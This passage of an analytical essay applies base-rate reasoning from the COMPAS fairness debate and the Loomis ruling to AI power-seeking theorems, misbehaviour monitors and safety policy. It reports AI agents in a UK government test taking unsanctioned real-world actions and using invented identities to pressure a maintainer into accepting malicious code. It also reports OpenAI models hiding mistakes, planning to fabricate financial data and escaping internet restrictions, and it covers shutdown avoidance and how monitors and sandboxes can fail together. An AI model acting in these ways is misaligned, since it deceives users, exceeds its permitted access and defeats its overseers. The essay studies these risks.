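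On these assumptions, COMPAS would fail both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's. A white defendant with a higher-risk rating would be much more likely to commit a crime than a black defendant with the same rating, so the tool would overstate black defendants' risk. The theorems would not excuse these failures, since the base rates for crime would be equal. Northpointe's defence therefore depends on arrests being a fair measure of crime.

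If police caught 85 per cent of reoffenders in both groups, however, the base rates for crime would be 61 and 46 per cent, and the conflict between the standards would be slightly sharper than it looks in the arrest data. Nobody knows what share of reoffenders police actually catch in either group.

Mayson argues that the two explanations for unequal arrest rates need different remedies. If policing has skewed the records, the best solution is to predict some other event that the records capture more fairly, though she concedes that this is often very hard. If no such event exists, courts shouldn't use the prediction to detain anyone. She opposes adjusting a tool to fit an assumed rate of offending, because when the true rate is unknown, the adjusted tool would match neither the data nor any demonstrable fact. If the groups do offend at different rates, correcting the data won't help, and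 she would have courts respond to risk with support instead of detention where possible.

This division is sensible but hard to apply. Choosing a remedy requires knowing which explanation is right, and for many crimes the best evidence is the same arrest data whose accuracy is in doubt. Drug use is easier to assess because researchers can survey people about it.

### The probability of each goal

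In the power-seeking theorems, the probability of each reward function plays a role similar to the base rate. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that what optimal policies tend to do seems to depend on prior beliefs about the rewards. They avoided choosing those beliefs by counting each rearrangement of a reward function equally.

That count becomes a statement about probability in the special case where each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution. Rearranging the states then leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so there is only one arrangement to count, and the theorem's conclusion holds for it. But this assumes that no state is more likely than another to get a high reward, whereas developers train systems to make some outcomes more rewarding than others.

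The robot at the fork shows how much this matters. It can end up switched off or in room A, B or C, and it goes wherever the reward is highest. Suppose that a training process puts the highest reward on one favoured state 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise chooses equally among the remaining three. Each of those three then gets the highest reward about 3.3 per cent of the time. The favoured state could be any of the four:

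| Favoured state | Chance that the robot avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| Room A | 97% |
| Room B | 97% |
| Room C | 97% |
| Off | 10% |

The robot is very likely to avoid shutdown in three of the four placements, so the claim about "most" placements is true. It would still be true if the developers had deliberately made "off" the favoured state, in which case the robot would switch itself off nine times out of ten. We can't tell from the theorem which placement a real training process produces.

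Someone unsure about the placement could give each of the four placements a probability. If all four are equally likely, the robot avoids shutdown 75 per cent of the time, as in the earlier count of 24 arrangements. If the off state has an 80 per cent chance of being favoured, the robot avoids shutdown 27 per cent of the time. It is more likely to avoid shutdown than not when that chance is below about 54 per cent.

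Turner and colleagues write that "in the absence of prior information" one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions. Designers' efforts to specify good rewards count as prior information, but Turner and colleagues warn that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find.

The example gives some support to this last point. A developer has little use for a robot that always switches itself off. She probably wants it to work in room A until someone asks it to stop, but the model has no state that records whether anyone has asked. If she simply favours room A, the robot avoids the switch 97 per cent of the time. So a developer with good intentions may still not favour the shutdown state. But this argument rests on what developers want robots to do, and it would be just as strong if the model had one room or a thousand.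 Thorstad objects that we can learn little about an agent by counting permutations without assumptions about how it learns and what training it receives.

The evidence about AI systems' goals is much worse than the evidence in the fairness case. Arrest records may be biased, but researchers can sometimes check them against other sources. No comparable record exists of the goals that trained systems have, so researchers have to infer what a system is trying to achieve, if anything, from what it does.

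Mayson's standard for courts would rule out quoting either "three in four" or a reassuringly low figure as the chance that a real system will resist shutdown, because no data support either one. But a court that can't fairly measure a defendant's risk can refuse to detain him, and the law has good reasons to give him the benefit of the doubt. A developer still has to decide whether to release a system whose risk can't be measured, and it is far from obvious that the system should get the same benefit.

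### Tests for misbehaviour

Measuring behaviour avoids the need to know a system's goals, but it brings back the arithmetic of base rates in its original form. Suppose a developer runs a monitor that reads records of what an AI system did and flags suspicious cases. It catches 90 per cent of the bad cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. Here is what it would flag in 100,000 cases:

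| Share of cases that are bad | Bad cases flagged | Good cases flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |

The monitor has the same error rates in every row. When bad cases are rare, good cases are so numerous that wrongly flagging even 1 per cent of them produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Chouldechova applied the same relation to defendants, comparing racial groups rather than AI systems or settings.

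If a developer tested the monitor on cases of which one in ten was bad, 91 per cent of its flags would be right. Where one case in 1,000 is bad, the monitor could match that figure and still catch 90 per cent of the bad cases only if its false alarm rate fell from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent, or one good case in 11,100.

A monitor with a low PPV can still be useful. At one bad case in 1,000, staff would have to review about 12 flags for every real problem they found, which may be well worth it if the problem is serious. An automatic penalty would be harder to justify. The standards conflict here as they do in court, but a record wrongly flagged for review is not a person who can be treated unfairly. If a developer uses the monitor to flag human users for suspected misuse and closes their accounts, those wrongly flagged have much the same complaint that ProPublica made on behalf of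 defendants.

Counting the flags is also a poor way to estimate how often a system misbehaves. In the first row, the monitor flags 1,089 cases although only 100 are bad. The developer could subtract the false alarms she expects, but when misbehaviour is rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can ruin the estimate. If she believes the rate is 1 per cent when it is actually 0.9 per cent, she expects about 1,000 false alarms but gets only 989 flags, which suggests that the system never misbehaves. People can check each flag by hand, but that won't reveal the bad cases the monitor missed, just as checking arrests won't reveal the offenders police never caught.

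### Ten runs out of 122

By late 2026 there were some measurements of how often AI systems seriously misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs, using seven models, of a hacking challenge for AI agents on simulated computer networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet against real people and organisations.

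In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The rate differed a great deal between models. Two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs:

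| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

If these shares were the true rates, about 96 per cent of the flags from the monitor described above would be correct for Mythos 5, and about 73 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the numbers are small, and the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The usual margin of error for 10 out of 122, about 4 to 15 per cent, is too narrow because it is calculated as if the runs were independent.

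Even a precise figure would apply only to this test. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters meant to block dangerous hacking. The public doesn't get the models in that form. The challenge was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse their internet access. These conditions probably raised the rate of misbehavior, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

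AISI writes that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is" in other contexts, and it saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It was also unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real, and how far they believed the scenario was fictional. Agents may behave worse than they would in real use if they think they are in an exercise, or better if they suspect that testers are watching. The rate in ordinary use could differ from 8 per cent in either direction, though most everyday tasks give an agent far less reason to attack anyone.

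Treating the 8 per cent as a base rate for deployed systems would lead to bad decisions about monitoring. A developer would expect 89 per cent of the monitor's flags to be right, but if the true rate in deployment were one case in 1,000, only 8 per cent of the flags would be right.

The figure also depends on what counts as a case. AISI counted actions outside the scope of the test, which it found by combining automated scans of the agents' records with expert review. Like the number of arrests, that total could leave out undetected cases. A run can also contain many steps, so the share of steps that were unsanctioned would be much lower than the share of runs that included one.

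The ten runs also don't show how likely different goals are. AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the task it had set, and that the deception was a by-product. This is some evidence that harmful means can be useful to a system with an ordinary goal, but it doesn't show what share of goals would lead to such behaviour. The agents also didn't try to break out of their test environment or attack AISI's systems.

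A better estimate for deployed systems would need a much larger sample of ordinary use, a fixed definition of misbehaviour and a detection method with known error rates. If a system misbehaved once in 1,000 runs, a test of 122 independent runs would most likely include no misbehaviour. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 independent runs without misbehaviour.

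## The theorems in courts, regulation and AI safety policy

Judges and officials often have to act before anyone has a good measurement. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided on 13 July 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing. The court had ProPublica's error rates, but nobody had yet proved why they conflicted with Northpointe's figures. Kleinberg and colleagues posted their theorem two months later.

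### The Loomis ruling

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

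Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair legal procedure. He objected that Northpointe kept its scoring method secret, so he couldn't check it. The court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report and argue that the score was wrong. He also objected to being judged by what similar people had done. The court agreed that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk individuals, but thought a judge could still consider a score alongside other evidence.

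A New York State study had found COMPAS's accuracy satisfactory, but a 2007 study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study found that its general scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but its violence scale did not. Nobody had finished testing it on people in Wisconsin. The court cited these studies as reasons for caution and said in a footnote that it was in no position to judge the science.

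The court limited what judges could do with the scores rather than choosing a standard of accuracy or fairness. Judges may use a score to help decide whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it can't be the deciding factor, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

These limits are hard to keep apart in practice, because a judge who decides that someone can't live safely in the community will usually send him to prison. They are also hard to enforce. Loomis's judge had named the risk assessment as a reason for ruling out probation, but later said that the sentence would have been the same without it. The court accepted this, concluding that he had given the score "little or no weight". Most judges could say the same afterwards, but Abrahamson, in her concurrence in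 *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted judges to put meaningful reasoning on the record, which would at least make such a claim easier to check.

People described the ruling accurately but differently, depending on what they wanted from it. equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, announced in the headline of its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the court had affirmed the tool's use. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that the scores now needed warnings, as did the headline of *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review.

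### A warning without a denominator

The court required five cautions in any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score. One is that some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as having a higher risk of reoffending. Earlier in the opinion, the court had correctly quoted ProPublica's finding that black defendants were more likely "to be incorrectly judged to be at a higher risk". The caution leaves out "incorrectly", which weakens the complaint. The Wisconsin public defender's later post weakened it in the same way.

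A more precise caution would still leave a judge unsure what to do. Suppose the Broward County figures held in Wisconsin. A judge who learns that the false positive rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants might be inclined to discount a black defendant's rating. But the positive predictive value was slightly higher for black defendants, so discounting the rating would lead her to underestimate his chance of arrest.

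A judge would have a better reason to discount the rating if she thought police arrest black people more often for the same conduct. The unequal error rates by themselves are a reason to move the cutoff or to change what happens to people above it, but the judge who receives the caution can do neither at a single sentencing.

The court took a position on one conflict in the fairness literature, though not in that literature's terms. Loomis objected to any use of gender in calculating his score. Both sides apparently accepted that men reoffend more often than women on average, and the court reasoned that a tool that ignored this difference would misclassify both sexes. That is an argument for calibration within groups, even if that means treating people differently by sex.

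Suppose that 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women reoffend, and that a tool has a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 35 per cent for both. Chouldechova's identity then gives an FPR of 43 per cent for men and 19 per cent for women, so a man who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high rating as a woman who won't.

The court's argument also depended on how COMPAS uses gender, which the two sides disputed because the method was secret. According to the State, COMPAS compares each person with a "norming" group of the same sex. If a score is a rank within that group, a woman in the riskiest tenth of women gets the same score as a man in the riskiest tenth of men, although she is probably less likely to reoffend. The same score would then represent different risks for women and men, which is the error the court thought using gender prevented.

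The fairness theorems probably wouldn't have changed the outcome of Loomis's appeal, because he did not base it on race. But the court wanted the cautions revised as new evidence appeared, so a later version could have explained that the disparity results partly from the choice of which fairness standard to meet.

### Rules that require a test for bias

Green notes that regulations of government algorithms often call for tests of bias, citing the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, Canadian rules and several American bills. But a tool can pass one test and fail another. COMPAS, for example, roughly passes a test of equal PPVs but fails a test of equal error rates. If a rule doesn't name a measure, the seller can report whichever one its tool passes. Requiring exact equality on every measure wouldn't work either, because the theorems show that no realistic tool can comply where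 base rates differ. Somebody therefore has to choose a measure, and the public can judge that choice only if the results on the other measures are published too.

Green describes two common responses to the theorems. In the *fair contest response*, officials judge people only by how likely they are to reoffend, which means keeping equal PPVs or calibration and accepting unequal error rates. Northpointe and most of its academic defenders took this position. In the *formalism response*, officials weigh the measures against each other and try to balance them. Its supporters think the mathematics helps because it makes the choice visible. Kleinberg and co-authors wrote in 2019, in a passage that Green quotes, that algorithms "force us to make more explicit judgments about underlying principles".

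The law may allow fewer choices than the mathematics does. Green reports that American antidiscrimination law would generally bar proposals that give up calibration or equal PPVs in favour of other measures. An explicitly higher cutoff for black defendants would often count as *disparate treatment*, or treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Chouldechova's changed cutoffs, which would have wrongly flagged far fewer black defendants, appear to be of this kind. An official who concludes from the theorems that a court must pick one of two standards may find that only one of them is legal, though a legislature could change that.

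### Green's escape from the dilemma

Green thinks both responses are too narrow, and he illustrates this with an imaginary tool that never makes a mistake. On ProPublica's counts, it would rate 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants as high-risk. It would meet every condition in both fairness theorems, but a court that jailed everyone with a high rating would still jail black defendants at a much higher rate.

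He considers this unjust because he attributes the difference in reoffending to past and present discrimination, so the court would be punishing black communities for conditions that others imposed on them. He also believes that the difference is real and not just an effect of policing, which arrest records alone cannot establish. His argument only requires part of the difference to be real, though. If the difference came entirely from policing, jailing people because of it would be unjust simply because the groups would not actually reoffend at different rates.

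Green argues that the fairness literature assumes *formal equality*, which means treating like cases alike at the moment of decision. He prefers *substantive equality*, which aims to remove the social hierarchies that make the cases differ. Selbst and colleagues (2019) made a related criticism of the "formalism trap", the mistake of expecting a mathematical definition to capture everything people mean by fairness. Green grants that each definition captures something desirable, but his main objection is that people apply it to a single decision.

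The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholars Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin had already dealt with dilemmas like this one. Green illustrates their approach with college admissions in the United States. A college can judge all applicants by the same grades and test scores, which carries forward the effects of unequal schooling, or it can give disadvantaged applicants special treatment, which leads to lawsuits. The choice looks inescapable only if nothing else can change. A government could fund schools more equally, which would narrow the gap between applicants, and make it easier to live well without a degree, so that less depended on getting in.

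Green calls reforms of the first kind *relational*, because they change the relations between groups that produce the disparity, and reforms of the second kind *structural*, because they change how much depends on the decision. For defendants awaiting trial, the relational response would lower crime rates in disadvantaged communities. Green cites evidence that access to education, welfare or affordable housing reduces crime, and he would also repeal laws that criminalized ordinary conduct in order to subjugate minorities.

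The structural response would make a high-risk rating less harmful. Several places have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and according to Green, reoffending did not increase. Courts could also respond to high risk with practical support. Green cites research in which detention reduced crime in the short term but made defendants more likely to commit crimes later, with no net effect on crime, so releasing more people may harm public safety less than it seems.

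Green would choose a reform first, then ask whether an algorithm could help with it. Some algorithms could, such as software that clears old criminal records or helps people get welfare. In other cases he would build nothing. He reserves the ordinary fairness measures for decisions where the disparities neither reflect nor worsen a social hierarchy.

### What the escape leaves behind

Green accepts the theorems, writing that it is strictly impossible to satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness "when making decisions about individuals in an unequal society". His reforms would change both the society and the decisions. The relational response works towards equal base rates, which are one of the theorems' exceptions. In the earlier example of a tool with the same PPV and FNR for both races, Broward County's base rates produced a 17-point gap between the FPRs. If better schools and housing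 lowered the base rate for black defendants from 51 to 45 per cent, the gap would fall to about 8 points.

That could take decades, and it would not help a defendant with a hearing tomorrow. The structural response can work faster. If everyone with a higher-risk rating spent 30 days in jail, black defendants with no new arrest would spend about six more days there on average than white defendants with no new arrest. Cutting the stay to three days would reduce the difference to less than one day, although the error rates would stay the same.

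Changing what a rating leads to can also change which group has more reason to complain. If Broward County offered higher-risk defendants housing and drug treatment instead of jail, the people with most reason to object would be reoffenders who had been rated low-risk, because they would have missed out on help. A larger share of white reoffenders than of black reoffenders had been rated low-risk. The measures would still conflict, but the conflict would matter much less.

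As long as a court jails anyone because of predicted risk, someone must decide how much risk is enough. Green's method doesn't set that cutoff for a defendant charged with a serious violent crime, and he acknowledges that it offers questions rather than a precise plan. His best reply is that arguing over the cutoff takes attention away from whether to detain people at all, and that a tool certified as fair can make detention look like the natural response to risk. That is a good reason for a legislature to reconsider detention itself, but a court that detains people under the current law still has to set a cutoff.

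### SB 1047 and the argument from power-seeking

In AI policy, theorems are less closely connected to decisions. Thorstad lists three signs that governments and donors take the threat of human extinction or permanent disempowerment seriously. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened an international summit on the threat. In 2024 the non-profit Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on such risks. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill Thorstad describes as aimed largely at these risks.

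Thorstad writes that concern on this scale "should be grounded by a correspondingly strong argument", and he has argued that the power-seeking theorems don't provide one. Together, these claims suggest that policy has gone further than the argument supports. He doesn't claim that any policymaker in Sacramento or London relied on a theorem.

SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut the models down. The bill's findings named biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, which are threats from people using AI at least as much as from AI systems with goals of their own. The power-seeking theorems offer a reason why a system might resist being switched off, but legislators can have other reasons to require a way to shut down a dangerous machine. If Thorstad is right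 about the theorems, the case for guarding against weapons is unaffected.

Even the philosophical argument for catastrophe uses the theorems for only part of its work. Thorstad sets out a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
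- Building aligned ones will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
- Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people.
- This will grow until humanity as a whole loses power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The idea that power is useful for almost any goal supports the third and fourth claims. The others need evidence about technology, markets and what people could do to stop such a system.

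Much of the informal evidence for misalignment comes from small experiments. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts these results but thinks they are a long way from the disempowerment of humanity. He adds that language models understand instructions much better than those simple agents did. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

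A reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent will do during a long task. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes six cases that OpenAI published on 16 September 2026, including models that hid mistakes from users and inserted instructions for future versions of themselves. In one case, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and conceal this from the user. That model could presumably have explained, if asked, why fraud is wrong. The cases support Thorstad's demand for evidence about real systems more than his optimism, but inventing financial data is still far from ending human control of the world.

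### What safety cases rest on

Some of the strictest recent proposals come from AI companies, in the form of *safety cases*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. OpenAI wants no reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models) to continue without structured safety documentation. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

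OpenAI's August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, had given two reasons for the company's urgency. In July, its models had got round restrictions on internet access during cybersecurity tests and broken into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There were also early signs that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. Both are reasons for a developer to worry that don't depend on a theorem about optimal policies.

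The September guidelines are similarly practical. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they advise developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. They also advise developers to use partly trained models to attack the *sandboxes*, the closed environments in which training takes place, and to fix any weaknesses they find. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model that met them would need further checks before release.

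OpenAI recommends live monitors with high recall, meaning that they miss few cases of misbehaviour, and wants them to be able to alert staff and pause a training run automatically. This involves the same trade-off as a risk score, because a monitor that misses few cases will raise many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. OpenAI has in effect decided that a missed case is worse than an unnecessary pause, which is easier to justify for a computer program than for a defendant.

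OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. If a sandbox fails once in 100 attempts and a monitor misses one escape in ten, both fail once in 1,000 attempts only if the failures are independent. A model good enough at hacking to leave the sandbox may also be better than average at hiding from the monitor, and then the combined rate could be close to one in 100. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape, which tests the layers together but can find only the methods those models try.

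In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In an undated policy statement, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that Astra must undergo before wider use within the company. The reasons given in these documents are incidents, test results and laws.

Zero-error limits are compatible with all this, because a safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe, not that it can never fail. They could even improve a safety case. If a developer relies on a filter that chooses among a model's own responses, the theorem about such filters gives the developer a reason to state the remaining failure rate and defend it as acceptable. The developer can't work out that rate from incidents. OpenAI warned that its six reports don't show how often misalignment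 occurs, just as two arrests in Broward County couldn't establish a pattern.

### An excuse for inaction and a proof of danger

Northpointe was already defending its unequal error rates as unavoidable before the theorems appeared. In a passage that Green quotes, the company called them "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. The strongest version of this defence is that if the law requires a score to mean the same for every race, it seems wrong to penalise a company for failing another standard that no realistic tool could meet at the same time.

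That covers only the unavoidable part of the gap. The company still has to account for the rest, and the county still decides where to put the cutoff and what happens to the people above it. If a small difference is tolerable, Bell and colleagues' results suggest that even the unavoidable part is less rigid than it sounds. Minow warned that people who face dilemmas of equality "may become paralyzed with inaction", and a headline that calls bias mathematically inevitable encourages such paralysis.

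Regulators rarely ask for perfection. They can set a maximum failure rate, require tests that could detect a higher one, and refuse permission where the harm would be too great for any rate the tests can establish. A zero-error limit therefore wouldn't justify the same excuse if a developer argued that regulators shouldn't ask for evidence of safety because nobody can verify perfect safety.

The opposite misuse is to treat a power-seeking theorem as proof that advanced AI will be catastrophic. When criticised for lacking proof, people who cite the theorems in policy debates can reasonably answer that governments don't usually wait for proof when a mistake might be irreversible. A result about idealised agents can be a good reason to test whether real ones resist shutdown, even if it isn't enough to predict how the tests will turn out.

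Thorstad's best reply is that precaution against AI catastrophe takes money and attention away from poverty, global health and climate change, so a weak argument for the danger can do harm even if everyone who acts on it means well. This objection is strongest against expensive measures. Keeping a training run off the internet costs a company relatively little, and the July incident is reason enough to do it. Halting all frontier development would cost a great deal and would need a correspondingly stronger argument.

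For measures in between, the size of the risk matters. A $10 million precaution against an attack that would do $1 billion of damage pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of the attack by at least one percentage point. A count of reward functions can't show whether it does, and neither can a list of incidents that omits the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.
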